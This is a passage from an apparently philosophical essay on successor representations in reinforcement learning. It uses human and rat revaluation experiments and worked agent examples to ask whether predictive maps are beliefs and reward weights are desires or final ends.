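Ida Momennejad and colleagues published two experiments with this design in 2017. In the first, 58 people watched sequences of faces, scenes and objects, much like the sequences from A to E and from B to F, and then rated which starting picture they preferred. Each person played 20 games. The rewards changed in eight games, the connections changed in another eight, and nothing changed in the other four.

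Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024) summarise the result in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*: people did well above chance after both kinds of change, but far from perfectly, and slightly better after reward changes. The gap between reward and transition changes was 2.89 times its standard error, and the gap between transition changes and no change was 9.05 times its standard error. So people adjusted considerably to the new connections, though less than to the new rewards. They also answered more slowly after transition changes, as they might if they were then working out the route step by step.

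The same gap could appear in people who plan without a predictive map, if they learn new connections more slowly than new rewards. Momennejad and colleagues addressed this possibility in their second experiment by adding a policy revaluation, which required people to learn only about a reward. In the experiment, 115 people chose their way through the rooms of a castle. The researchers excluded 27 who had not learned the best choices before the change, and the remaining 88 each made one test choice in each condition.

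The odds that a participant switched to the better start were about 2.2 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change, and about 1.9 times as high as after a policy change. Switching did not differ reliably between transition and policy changes, and all three changes produced more switching than the control condition. A planner who was slow only at learning connections should have handled the policy change as well as the reward change, so this result favours a successor map.

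In both experiments, a mix of predictive map and one-step model fitted people's choices best. But Momennejad and colleagues compared this mix only with a map alone and a model alone. A map alone would never adapt to new connections, and a model alone would adapt equally well to every change. People clearly did neither, so the comparison was a weak test of the mix.

Giallanza and colleagues offer another rival explanation of the gap between reward and transition changes, based on memory for particular events. Their program stores each picture with its outcome and a context, which is a running blend of recent pictures. When a picture appears, the program compares it and the current context with all its records, then averages the recorded outcomes, giving the closest matches the most weight. They report that the program reproduces people's results in the first experiment, although it has no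 table of long-run predictions. So although a predictive map would be expected to produce the gap, a learner without one could show it too.

### Repairing the map by replay

People in these experiments partly adapted to transition and policy changes, which they couldn't have done with a stored map alone. They may have planned with a separate one-step model, or somehow updated the map before they chose.

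Russek and colleagues had already simulated an agent that recalculates its map from a one-step model before each choice. That agent copes with a blocked path, but they found that it fails a policy revaluation. It first learned to reach a reward from two starting places, and was then placed in a corner, where it found a larger reward. Back at one of the starting places, it still headed for the smaller reward. Its one-step model included every step to the corner, but it also used a record of its past choices to calculate the map, and in those choices it had always turned away from the corner.

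Their solution was an agent that learns from memories. It stores each step it takes, and between choices it draws stored steps at random, favouring recent ones, and learns from each as though it were happening again. For successor features, its rule can be written as

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + η[φ + γψ(s′, a*) − ψ(s, a)]

where a* is the action with the highest value of ψ(s′, a)·w. The ordinary rule uses the action that the agent's policy chooses next. The replay rule uses the action that looks best under the current weights, whatever the agent did on the occasion it is remembering.

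In the juice maze, the old map's prediction for the right turn was (0, 0.9, 0) for water, food and juice. Suppose the agent has tried the juice once or twice, so it knows what taking it brings, and its weights are now (0.1, 0.1, 1). It recalls turning right at the start and arriving in the right-hand passage, where the best action is now to take the juice. With γ at 0.9 and η at 0.5, replaying this memory once changes the prediction to (0, 0.45, 0.45), and a second replay changes it to about (0, 0.23, 0.68). The value of turning right rises from 0.09 to 0.495 and then to about 0.70 without the agent moving. A real trip to the juice would have the same effect as one replay.

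Replay also works when connections change. The hungry agent's memory of entering the left passage was still accurate after the passages swapped, and replaying it would have passed the new prediction of food back to the start.

Russek and colleagues let their agent replay 10,000 stored steps after each change, and it then solved all the revaluation tasks. With too little replay, it could still adapt to new rewards but failed when the task changed the transitions or required a new policy. An agent that uses replay to update stored action values instead of a map fails all the tasks when it has too little replay. An experiment could test whether people use replay to repair a predictive map. If they do, shortening their rests or giving them a distracting task should impair their choices much more after transition and policy changes than after reward changes.

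The replay rule also affects the argument about belief and desire, because it uses the weights to correct the map. An agent that replays can infer that it would now take the juice, much as the woman who stops liking fish can infer that she will order something else. Its map then describes what it would do given its present ends, so the map predicts its behaviour better but depends just as much on what it wants.

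### A map that ignores past choices

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in a larger experiment, reported in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*. They tested 520 people online, half high-risk drinkers and half low-risk. Half of each group searched the rooms of a virtual apartment for cash, and the other half moved through a virtual bar to collect glasses of their favourite drink.

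Each apartment or bar had ten rooms and four possible paths. In the first four trials, the program made participants take each path once. They then had 20 free choices, by the end of which most had settled on the best path. Musial and colleagues excluded those who hadn't. Participants next made nine trips, three from each of three middle rooms, and something changed during these trips. Finally, they chose five times from the first room without seeing where their choices led. Each participant did this five times in different surroundings, each time with a different kind of change or with no change that affected the best path.

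The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment give the clearest comparison with the earlier work. For a typical person in this group, the estimated odds of switching to the newly best path were about 1,190 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change. This ratio exaggerates the gap in the overall percentages, but the gap was large by any measure. After a transition change, people switched no more than they did when the best path stayed the same. So far, this fits a predictive map even better than the first experiments did.

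The policy change doesn't fit, because people adapted to it about as well as they did to an ordinary reward change, even though the large reward appeared on a path they had learned to avoid. A map of their past choices should have contained almost nothing about that path. Musial and colleagues checked whether people had explored the worst path often enough to learn about it anyway. Participants had chosen it on only about 1 per cent of learning trials, and those who chose it more often did no better after the policy change.

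Musial and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a map that assumes a random policy. After taking each path once, people may have formed predictions that treat all the paths as equally likely, and kept those predictions even as they repeatedly chose the best path. Such a map would have an entry well above 0 for the neglected path, so a new reward there would affect that path's estimated value. But the map would still fail after a transition change, because its predictions for the first room would rest on the old connections. The best-fitting version also leaves out rooms that aren't goals and shares control with a model-free learner.

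A learner who corrects predictions one step at a time needs more than one walk along each path. People might have used an eligibility trace, which would update the predictions for every room on a path at once. They might also have started with a one-step model and converted it into a map so that later choices would take less computation. In that case, the people who ignored the new connections once had the kind of knowledge that would have let them take those connections into account when planning.

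Musial and colleagues proposed this map only after seeing that none of the learners they had simulated in advance matched the results. They can't rule out that people were planning but learned rewards faster than connections. Such a planner would do well after reward and policy changes and badly after transition changes, as people did. In the 2017 experiment, people's performance after the policy change was evidence against this explanation, but here it is consistent with it.

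Two other findings favour the map. Across all 520 people, the map mixed with model-free learning scored 125.79 on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The planner with the same addition scored 130.94, which is modestly worse because lower scores are better. The low-risk drinkers in the apartment also answered about 47 milliseconds faster after transition changes than after reward changes. Someone tracing the new connections should not have been faster, and in the 2017 experiment people were slower. The map could explain the faster answers, because a person whose map and weights at the first room are unchanged has nothing new to consider. More trips through the changed rooms would be a better test, because a slow planner would eventually adapt, unlike a person with only a map.

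People adapted less well to new rewards in the bar than in the apartment. In the best-fitting model, the map's share in their choices was 0.63 in the bar and 0.69 in the apartment, and the model-free learner made up the rest. High-risk and low-risk drinkers did not differ in this respect. How far people keep predictions and rewards separate may therefore depend on the setting, although Musial and colleagues can only speculate about why a bar would matter.

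### How exploration shapes the map

Forcing people down every path may have given them a more neutral map than they would have formed on their own. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) uses simulations to examine how an animal's early exploration affects what it learns later, with the aim of explaining some old results with rats. Rats that explore a maze without food learn faster when food appears, and Karn and Munn found that they learn fastest if their earlier visits ended where the food would later be.

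Sutherland and Linggard ran a similar experiment in a pool with a hidden platform. Rats that had first experienced the platform in a different place began by going to the wrong spot, so they took longer to find it than rats new to the pool. Once they had learned where it was, their knowledge of the pool helped them overtake the new rats.

Menezes and colleagues gave simulated agents 50 unrewarded trips through a grid of 100 squares. For some agents, each trip ended at the square that would later bring a reward. For others, it ended at a different square or after a fixed number of steps. All these agents later learned faster than an agent with no experience of the grid, but those whose trips had ended at the reward square generally learned fastest. Their predictive maps already resembled that of an agent trained with rewards, especially near the goal. Agents that used replay to learn action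 values, without a predictive map, did not show these differences.

The simulation overstates the effect of exploration alone. If an agent's trips ended at a particular square, Menezes and colleagues made the agent rehearse staying there, to imitate the time rats spend confined in a goal box. This rehearsal increased the map's entries for that square, and the agents failed to learn the task without it.

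The slant in each agent's map came from where the experimenters chose to end its 50 trips, not from what the agent wanted, because it had no reward to pursue during those trips. In the juice maze, an observer could tell from two maps which agent had preferred food, but only by assuming that each agent had chosen its own path. So a map that favours one destination may be evidence of an old desire, or only of where circumstances took the agent.

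### New worth or new information

Premise 3 is that the weights can change without any error in the map, as a desire can. People's ability to adjust to new rewards without relearning the routes seems to support it. But these experiments changed the amount of money or drink in a particular place. Someone who finds cash in a drawer that used to be empty has learned a fact about the drawer and wants money no more than before.

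The successor representation puts this fact in the weights because its features are places, and the weight on each place combines how much money is there with how much the person wants money. If the only feature were "euros found", the weight on a euro would stay the same, and the prediction of how many euros each path brings would have to change. A person who used this feature would fail after a reward change because the prediction at the start would be out of date. The features therefore determine whether the same discovery counts as a change in worth or a change in the world.

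Adams and Dickinson's experiment, in which rats were made sick after eating sugar pellets, is closer to a change in desire because the pellets themselves became repellent. The game of stolen gems is also closer, because the prices changed while the gems in each city stayed the same, although a price is also a fact about what a gem will fetch. The revaluation experiments support a division between predictions of where a path leads and records of what is rewarding there. People's success in finding the cash doesn't establish whether those records are desires.

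### Learning a fact and using it

Failure after a transition change is a problem for the claim that the map's predictions are beliefs. Someone who believes that A leads to C, and then learns that C now leads to F, should be able to conclude that A leads to F. Beliefs normally combine in this way, so if the map's predictions don't combine with what the person has just learned, they lack one of the main characteristics of belief.

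This objection assumes that people had learned the new fact, and there is good reason to think they had in the first 2017 experiment. During the second phase, Momennejad and colleagues repeatedly asked people which middle picture they now preferred, and moved on once a person had chosen the better one three times or had seen 20 pictures. So in many games, people knew that D had become better than C and had earlier seen that B leads to D, but they sometimes failed to combine these two facts.

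The evidence from Musial and colleagues is less clear. In the rooms where the connections changed, people had only one available action, so their choices couldn't show whether they had noticed where it now led. The model that fits them best doesn't update its map during this phase. If that is accurate, people didn't update their maps even for the rooms where they encountered the new connections. This would be a more basic failure than a missed inference, and it would conflict with Premise 2, that the agent corrects ψ when ψ mispredicts what happens.

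At the end of each condition, Musial and colleagues also asked people to rate how much cash or drink each choice in the first room would lead to. These ratings showed the same main pattern as the choices, so people's considered estimates were out of date as well as their quick decisions. This counts against the explanation that people had accurate beliefs all along and merely acted out of habit.

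A better reply is that people sometimes fail to combine ordinary beliefs too. A man knows that his favourite café has moved across the river and that the bridge closes at eight, yet he arranges to walk there at nine. His mistake doesn't show that he lacked either belief. If a friend asks how he plans to cross, he sees the problem immediately. Perhaps a belief only needs to be available to combine with others when the person has the time and a reason to combine them.

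The experiments don't rule this out. Participants in the apartment had up to 15 seconds for each test choice but typically took about half a second, and nobody asked them to trace the route aloud or say which room came after which. If they had been asked, some might have found the right path, as the man would have found his mistake. An experiment with such prompts could distinguish people who never learned the new connections from those who learned them but didn't use them.

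On this more lenient standard, a predictive map can count as belief only if the agent can update it to match what else it knows. It could do this by replay or, to a limited extent, by recalculating the map from a one-step model. An agent that can only multiply ψ by w can do neither. However long it waits at the start of the maze, it will not work out that the passages have swapped, because only another trip can correct its map. This fits the phrase that Momennejad and colleagues used for such behaviour, and that Musial and colleagues quote, a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

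The random-policy map is more like a belief than a map of the agent's own choices is, because it depends less on what the agent used to want. People who use one can notice a reward on a path they have long ignored. But it handles changed connections no better. Removing the influence of past ends takes away one reason to doubt that the map is a belief, but it doesn't connect the map with the rest of what the agent knows.

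## When the features already encode what is valued

As the cash example showed, the choice of features affects what goes into the map and what goes into the weights. Premise 1, that the agent's estimate of an action's value is exactly ψ·w, is true of every agent that uses successor features, but it doesn't settle that choice, because many other pairs of map and weights would make it equally true.

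### One value, many splits

The thirsty agent in the small maze has the features "water reached" and "food reached", with weights of (1, 0.2). Suppose its designer replaces these features with "water plus food" and "water minus food". Reaching the water now has the features (1, 1), and reaching the food has the features (1, −1). If the designer also changes the weights to (0.6, 0.4), water is still worth 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and food is still worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The map at the start becomes

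ψ(left) = (0.9, 0.9)

ψ(right) = (0.9, −0.9)

The left turn is worth 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.9 and the right turn 0.54 − 0.36 = 0.18, exactly as before.

The same thing works for any invertible matrix A, which means any way of mixing the features that can be undone. The new features are Aφ, the new map is Aψ, and the new weights are A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. Then

(Aψ)·(A⁻ᵀw) = ψᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = ψ·w

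In the example, the rows of A are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The learning rule for the map only adds and scales, so the two maps also match at every stage of learning. If the designer supplies the weights, nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them.

Food is worth 0.2 to the second agent, but someone who read its weights as a list of its ends might think it wants to avoid food, because it puts a positive weight on "water minus food". The weights also depend on the units. If the designer measured water in centilitres instead of litres, the weight on water would fall to a hundredth of its old size, but the agent would value the same amount of water just as much.

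The worth of each outcome, φ·w, is the same under every mixture. A defender of the argument can therefore say that the agent's ends lie in what each outcome is worth to it. That seems right, but nobody can work out φ·w from the weights alone.

Suppose the features are "water plus a fifth of the food" and "food". The thirsty agent's weights are then (1, 0), and its first feature is its reward. The agent has lost nothing, because it still goes to the food when it becomes hungry. Its weights, which would have been (0.1, 1) on the original features, are then (0.1, 0.98) on the new ones. But a designer who saw the thirsty agent's weight of 0 might drop the second feature to save memory. The agent would then have its reward as its only feature, with a weight of 1, which is the limiting case that Barreto and colleagues mention.

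The map now contains all the evaluation. No positive weight on the single feature could make the agent prefer food to water, so when it gets hungry it has to relearn its map by walking, as a Q-learner would relearn its values. Mixing features changes how the weights look, while dropping a feature reduces the number of ends the weights can express.

### Where features come from

Barreto and colleagues gave the simulated robot arm 12 features, each equal to 1 minus the distance from its tip to one of the 12 targets. (They added the 1 to keep the rewards positive.) They calculated the reward for each task in the same way, so each feature was the reward function for one target, and the weights selected the current target. Each entry in the map was therefore an estimate of value for one target. The arm's physical state consisted of four numbers, the angles and speeds of its two joints. If these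 had been the features, no weights could have expressed the end of reaching a target, because distance isn't a weighted sum of angles and speeds.

In the four rooms, the agent could sense which of the 12 objects it was touching, but the hand-made features recorded only the object's class. This did not hurt its performance on the tasks it faced, since all objects in a class brought the same reward. But with these features, the agent could never come to want one object more than another of the same class.

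When Barreto and colleagues had the agent learn its features instead, they trained a small neural network on data from the first 20 tasks. All the tasks shared one set of features, but each had its own weights, and training adjusted both until their product matched the rewards. Because most transitions brought no reward, they kept every rewarded one and discarded 75 per cent of the others. This training pushes the network to distinguish two events only if some task rewarded them differently. If water and juice had brought the same reward in all 20 tasks, the agent might have ended up with one feature for both. The training also doesn't favour separate features for "water" and "food" over mixtures of the two.

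Learned features are also hard to revise. The stored maps predict the old features, so a large change in the features makes the maps outdated.

Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments*, wanted features that also describe what a robot sees. Their robot had to find its way through mazes using camera or depth images. They trained its features to reduce the sum of two errors:

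(r − φ·w)² + (s − d(φ))²

Here s is the robot's recent images and d is a second network that tries to rebuild those images from the features. The first error is large if the features can't predict reward. The second is large if they leave out anything visible, whether or not it has ever been rewarding. Features trained this way depend less on past rewards, though how much less varies with the object. A wall fills much of the image and a distant traffic cone marking the goal fills very little, so the features may encode the cone mainly because it helps predict reward.

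The choice of split mattered in practice for the same robot. Its features changed from one maze to the next, which would have made its old weights meaningless. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a matrix for each earlier maze to translate the current features back into the old ones, so that the old weights could still be used.

Forward-backward networks learn their features without any task rewards, so past rewards have no direct influence on the features. The differences between destinations that the features capture depend on what helps to predict where the training policies lead. A limited number of features must still leave out some differences, and one of those could matter later.

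### Ends that need their own feature

Some ends can't be expressed by any weights until someone adds a feature for them. Suppose an agent wants at least one cup of water on its trip and has no use for more. Its only feature is the number of cups it drinks, and there is no discounting. One route always provides one cup. Another provides either three cups or none, with equal probability. The map has an entry of 1 for the safe route and 1.5 for the risky one, so with any positive weight the agent takes the risky route and gets no water half the time.

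The map contains only the average number of cups for each route. A third route, with an even chance of two cups or none, therefore has an entry of 1, the same as the safe route. Any formula for combining the map with the weights would give both routes the same value.

The remedy is a feature that equals 1 when the agent drinks its first cup and 0 for every later cup. The expected total of this feature is the chance of getting at least one cup, which is 1 for the safe route and 0.5 for each of the others. If the feature has a weight of 1, the agent takes the safe route. To use this feature, the agent has to keep track of whether it has already had a drink.

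Few agents would need to distinguish the first cup from the second unless they might want only one. Still, adding a feature for the first cup makes a new end possible without making the agent pursue it. An agent with both features tries to get as many cups as possible if all its weight is on the number of cups, and tries to make sure of one if all its weight is on the first cup.

### Maps of valued outcomes

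In some models of the mind, the map predicts only outcomes that already matter. In *Difficulty in Cessation of Undesired Habits*, Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2020) simulate a smoker, drinker or gambler who tries to stop after many years. A chain of ten states leads to a reward of 1, for example from buying cigarettes. A full successor representation would predict visits to all ten states. This model gives each state only one number, the discounted expectation of reaching the purchase, which the smoker learned during the years of never resisting. With γ at 0.97, this number rises from about 0.76 in the first state to 1 in the last. A single weight, which starts at 1, converts these numbers into values.

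The smoker now begins to resist, and 75 per cent of the time stays put instead of moving on. Shimomura and colleagues assume that the old map is too ingrained to change, so only the weight can adapt. Each time the smoker holds back, the purchase does not come closer, although the map predicted it would, and the weight falls a little. When the smoker gives in and reaches the purchase, the reward is larger than expected and the weight rises again. With their learning rate of 0.5, the weight would eventually settle into a pattern, falling on average from about 0.8 to 0.6 during each attempt and jumping back to 0.8 at the purchase.

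The cigarettes bring a reward of 1 throughout, and only the smoker's behavior changes, but an observer who watched the weight fall would think that the smoker had come to care less about them. Shimomura and colleagues also simulated a smoker with the full successor representation, again with a rigid map. The weights on the states before the purchase became negative, although those states carried no penalty. Weights learned from errors in value can compensate for errors in the map, and these compensated for a map that predicted the purchase too soon.

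These results come only from simulations, although the map that best fitted people's choices in the virtual apartment also left out rooms that weren't goals. Such a map limits what a person can come to want. If a café opened halfway along the smoker's route, the map would have no prediction for reaching it, so no reward weight could make the smoker set out for it.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals learn a separate value function for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt. The animal then adds these up according to its current needs:

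V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

V₁ might be the value of a place in terms of food, and m₁ the animal's need for food. Mathematically, these are successor features, with amounts of each reward as the features and needs as the weights. Millidge and colleagues call V₁ a value and Barreto and colleagues would call it a prediction, so whether it sounds like a desire or a belief depends partly on the name.

Millidge and colleagues apply the model to an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled sugar solution and another signalled unpleasantly salty water. The experimenters then gave the rats an injection that mimics severe salt deprivation, which they had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. An agent with only one stored value for each lever would have kept avoiding the salt lever at first. In the model, the prediction of salt stays the same and the need for salt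 goes from negative to positive. This works only if the rats were already predicting salt while they disliked it. Millidge and colleagues assume that they were, because salt matters so much to the body that a feature for it may have evolved.

The model saves memory by ignoring everything else. In a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of object, it stored 108 numbers, compared with 1,296 for the successor representation, and adapted about as well when a different object became valuable. But someone has to fix the types of reward in advance, whereas the successor representation can handle a new reward in any square.

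The features in this grid also encoded a valuation. Each reward type gave 5 for its own object and −0.1 for every other square. The need multiplied both numbers, so for an agent that needed only one object, the reward for that object was 50 times as large as the penalty for a step, however strong the need.

In another version of the model, needs also affect how fast the animal learns. The correction to each prediction is proportional to the square of the need, so an animal that is half as hungry learns about food a quarter as fast. Millidge and colleagues cite evidence that fish preferred a stimulus to an equally palatable alternative more strongly if they had first met the stimulus while hungry than while full. In this version, the map is likely to be less accurate about whatever the animal didn't need when it was learning. Premise 2 still holds, since only a wrong prediction changes the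 map, but the size of the change depends on what the animal wants.

To look for separate reward types in the brain, they reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that had seen cues for different amounts of juice and banana. The type of reward reliably affected how seven of the neurons responded to value. Few of the neurons responded to only one type, and most seemed to encode a mixture of the errors for juice and banana. A simulated network learned the correct values from such mixtures. If this small sample is typical, the brain's features may be more like "water plus food" than "water", and a researcher looking for the weight on food in a single cell might not find it.

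### Values in how possibilities are divided

Designers can choose an artificial agent's features, but people have to divide up the world for themselves. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that these divisions contain some of a person's values. In one example, Masha, an atheist raised in a religious Jewish household, no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and may choose a different meal than if she had asked whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly values her old way of life.

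On the rival view, such divisions can be evidence of values without being values themselves. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. Suppose there are three robots in a hedge maze, one to trim the hedges, one to find the way out and one to clear the paths. The first needs to represent the height of the hedges, while the second needs only a floor plan. For each robot, a designer could calculate which representation leads to the most reward, after subtracting a penalty for the computation it requires. An observer might then guess a robot's task from its representation, but the reward fully explains the representation.

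Aronowitz argues that a person's current rewards don't explain their divisions in this way. In an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which is where French tends to use a new verb and German doesn't. Other divisions follow walls and doorways, or a person's history, as Masha's do. Aronowitz holds that these divisions are part of what people value, because they carry information about values and have understandable sources other than current rewards.

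By this standard, the agent that learned its features in the four rooms is more like Masha than like the hedge robots. Its features came from the rewards of the first 20 tasks, and it kept using them for the other 230, so its current weights don't explain its features.

But it doesn't follow that the features are values just because they have sources other than current rewards, since most of a person's beliefs do too. It is hard to say what French speakers would be valuing when they notice changes of direction. Masha's case is more persuasive because her division began with something she valued, though that may show only where the division came from.

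*Goals and the Structure of Experience* makes the connection even closer by defining an agent's states in terms of its goals. An experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek word for an end, if the goal ranks them equally. If someone only wants to reach the park, all six routes there belong to one state. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form one state and the rest form another. The idea comes from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who thought that people group different objects as cups because they can all be used to quench thirst.

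If this is right, an agent can't first describe the world and then decide what it wants, because it has no states until it has a goal. But the definition relies on probabilities of observations, and the theory assumes a model of the environment that stays fixed when the goal changes. A person who decides to get coffee can regroup the six routes only if they know which ones pass the café, and where the café is doesn't depend on their goal.

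Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, applied an earlier version of the theory to rats that chose between two wells of sugar solution. They described each rat's goal by three weights, for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side. The weights on amount and delay were larger than those for simulated rats that chose at random. The researchers selected the three features and then fitted the weights, so the experiment didn't test whether the rats' goals had shaped their states. They also separated features from weights in a way that the theory is supposed to make unnecessary.

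If description and evaluation can't be separated at all, an agent might have besires, which are single states that represent the world as beliefs do and motivate as desires do. One candidate is the judgement that a friend needs help, if making that judgement already involves being moved to help. Critics reply that a depressed man can see that his friend needs help without feeling moved to do anything, so the judgement and the motivation must be separate states.

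The agent whose only feature is reward comes closest to having a besire. Its 0.9 for the left turn is an estimate of future reward that changes when it proves wrong, and it also makes the agent go left. A Humean could still say that the agent has one permanent desire, for reward, and that 0.9 is its belief about how much it will get. This description is consistent, but it makes the agent's preference for water over food part of a belief. In Reward Bases, by contrast, the prediction of food has no effect on choice when the need for food is zero, so, like the depressed man's judgement, it is not a besire.

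### What changing the worth of water reveals

An agent may have a feature for water only because water was once rewarding, but its prediction of water can still be an ordinary prediction. Similarly, a harbour office publishes tide tables for ports and not for empty beaches because ships need to dock, but whether it is right to predict high water at noon doesn't depend on what anyone wants. In the model of the salt experiment, the prediction of salt was the same whether salt was repellent or attractive.

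An experimenter who can inspect an agent can test this by changing only what something is worth, then checking which numbers must change for the agent's values to be correct. For example, suppose water becomes half as valuable to the thirsty agent.

| Features | Weights | Map for the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Water, food | Change from (1, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.2) | Stays at (0.9, 0) |
| Water plus food, water minus food | Change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.35, 0.15) | Stays at (0.9, 0.9) |
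| Reward only | Stay at 1 | Changes from 0.9 to 0.45 |

Mixing the features spreads the change over both weights but moves none of it into the map. So a single weight is hard to interpret, because many splits give the same values, but the distinction between the weights as a whole and the map remains clear. When reward is the only feature, the test correctly finds the worth of water in the map.

The experimenter should also change other things while keeping worth the same, and check whether the weight stays the same. The simulated smoker would fail this second test, because the weight on cigarettes fell when only the smoker's conduct had changed.

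These tests answer the objection that a prediction must be evaluative if the feature it predicts was chosen for its importance. They don't show that all of an agent's evaluation is in its weights, because some trade-offs can be built into the features, where the weights can't alter them. When reward is the only feature, reaching water counts five times as much as reaching food whatever the weight. In the Reward Bases grid, changing the need for a single object doesn't alter that object's worth relative to the cost of a step. The discount factor fixes the trade-off between sooner and later in a similar way. The robot arm's features are less restrictive than they look, since a weight of −1 on closeness to a target would make the arm avoid that target.

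Missing features are harder to classify. An agent that has a feature for shade, with a weight of 0, doesn't care about shade but could start to as soon as the weight changed. An agent with no feature for shade would first have to learn the feature and then a map that predicts it. Neither agent wants shade, and the missing feature doesn't make the second agent want anything else. If all the second agent's weights were 0, it would have no reason to prefer one action to another. This counts against Aronowitz's claim that the divisions are themselves values.

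An agent's features still affect how well it serves the ends it has. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza always chooses what he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes and forgets about coatings, although he knows a visible coating protects birds much better. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds. It seems simpler to say that he cares about them and left out a distinction that mattered. If he changed his order as soon as someone reminded him about coatings, that would support this description, but if he kept forgetting despite repeated reminders, we might reasonably wonder how much he cared.

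## Whether the weights are desires, and whether they are final

Changing the worth of water shows which of an agent's numbers record that worth, but not whether those numbers are desires or whether they are final. According to premise 3, the weights are desires because they can change without any error in the map. According to premise 4, they are final because only they assign value that isn't derived from something else. Whether either premise holds depends partly on how the agent got its weights.

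### Learned weights and instructions

An agent that learns its weights corrects them when an outcome brings more or less reward than predicted, as the salty water case showed. Judged by direction of fit, a learned weight is therefore a belief about reward, although it also moves the agent to act.

Barreto and colleagues set the simulated robot arm's weights themselves. Nothing the arm could sense would count against its weight of 1 on the current target. If someone moved the target out of reach, the map would come to predict that the arm never touches it, but the weight would stay at 1 and the arm would still get as close as it could. The designers might have typed in the wrong target, but that would be a mistake about what they wanted, and the arm would have no evidence of it.

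Barreto and colleagues also suggest that an agent could work out its weights from what it observes, before it receives any reward. A lamp at the entrance to the maze might shine blue when the task is to find water and red when it is to find food. If an agent relied on the lamp, its weight on water would depend on a belief about the task, and it could get its weights wrong if the bulb was dirty.

In all these cases w can change without any error in ψ, so premise 3 is true as stated. But it shows only that the weights aren't beliefs about where actions lead, and they can still be beliefs about something else.

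Barreto and colleagues' point about availability means that a weight can even be the product of a belief and a desire. If the tank is empty half the time, the weight on reaching it may be 0.5 although the agent values water at 1. A better feature, "water drunk" instead of "tank reached", would separate the two. The map's entry would then fall from 0.9 to 0.45, because the tank is empty half the time, and the weight would be 1. The value is still 0.45, but the agent's expectation about the tank is now in the map, where beliefs belong according to the argument.

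### The bell and the food

Suppose a bell sounds every time an agent eats, and the agent has the features "bell heard" and "food eaten". Each meal has φ = (1, 1) and brings a reward of 1, all of it due to the food. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5. At the first meal the agent predicts 0 and receives 1, so the rule adds 0.5 to each weight. The prediction for the next meal is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct, and learning stops. The weights (0, 1) would fit the rewards equally well, but the rule adds the same amount to both weights at each meal, so they stay equal. With a smaller learning rate, the agent would need more meals to reach the same result.

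Suppose the agent reaches a fork. Two steps to the left, a bell sounds but there is no food. Two steps to the right there is water, on which the agent has a weight of 0.4. If the agent has an accurate map, it predicts a bell and no food on the left, but it still goes left because that turn is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the right turn is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

By the reasoning of premise 4, the bell is a final end. Its value doesn't come through the map, because the agent doesn't expect the bell to lead to anything. Yet the bell has a positive weight only because it used to accompany food.

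If the agent is still learning, its interest in the bell won't last. The first time the bell sounds without food, the agent expects 0.5 and receives nothing, so the bell's weight falls to 0.25, and the next time to 0.125. Ordinary meals push the weight back up, but if they keep alternating with bells alone, the weights approach (0, 1). This looks like the correction of a mistake. Similarly, a woman who always orders pizza with olives and anchovies may think she likes both. When she finally eats the olives alone and finds them dull, she will probably say that she was wrong to think she liked them, not that she has stopped liking them.

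But a designer could freeze the weights before the agent hears the bell alone, and the agent would then keep going to the bell for as long as it ran. At the first fork, the frozen agent and the learning agent have the same map and weights, and they make the same choice for the same reason. If wanting something for its own sake means pursuing it without expecting anything further from it, both agents want the bell for its own sake, though the learning agent will later find out that the bell is not rewarding. So a final end can rest on a misjudgement. Premise 4 is right about how the agent uses its weights, but it doesn't follow that the weights identify what the agent finds rewarding.

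Animals sometimes behave like the agent at the fork. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. They repeatedly gave rats a cue followed by sugar solution, then made the sugar repellent by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. In the test, the rats pressed a lever that produced the cue but no sugar. Rigoli concludes that the rats wanted the cue itself, since the sugar no longer attracted them.

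Rigoli uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule to explain how a cue gains value, and this rule is the agent's weight rule with a single feature. But the rats' cue came before the food, so learning only from immediate rewards would have given it no value. The rats must have learned more like an agent that uses errors in its value estimates to correct its weights.

The rats may instead have had an outdated estimate of the cue's value, since they had learned something new about sugar but nothing new about the cue. This interpretation fits the finding that animals gradually stop working for a cue that keeps appearing without food. But an animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one place may respond again in another, and Rigoli notes that nobody has established whether animals would also start working for the cue again. If they did, the cue's value would be harder to explain as an estimate that experience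 corrects.

### Three places to look for final ends

An agent might have weights for water and food of (1, 0.2) in the morning, when it is thirsty, and (0.1, 1) at noon, after it has drunk. If its final ends are its current weights, then its final ends have changed. We wouldn't normally say that a person's final ends have changed because they have had a drink and now want lunch. The body needs water and food all day, and the weights change so that the agent meets both needs. Its final ends might instead lie in the rule that sets the weights, or in the reward signal that trains them.

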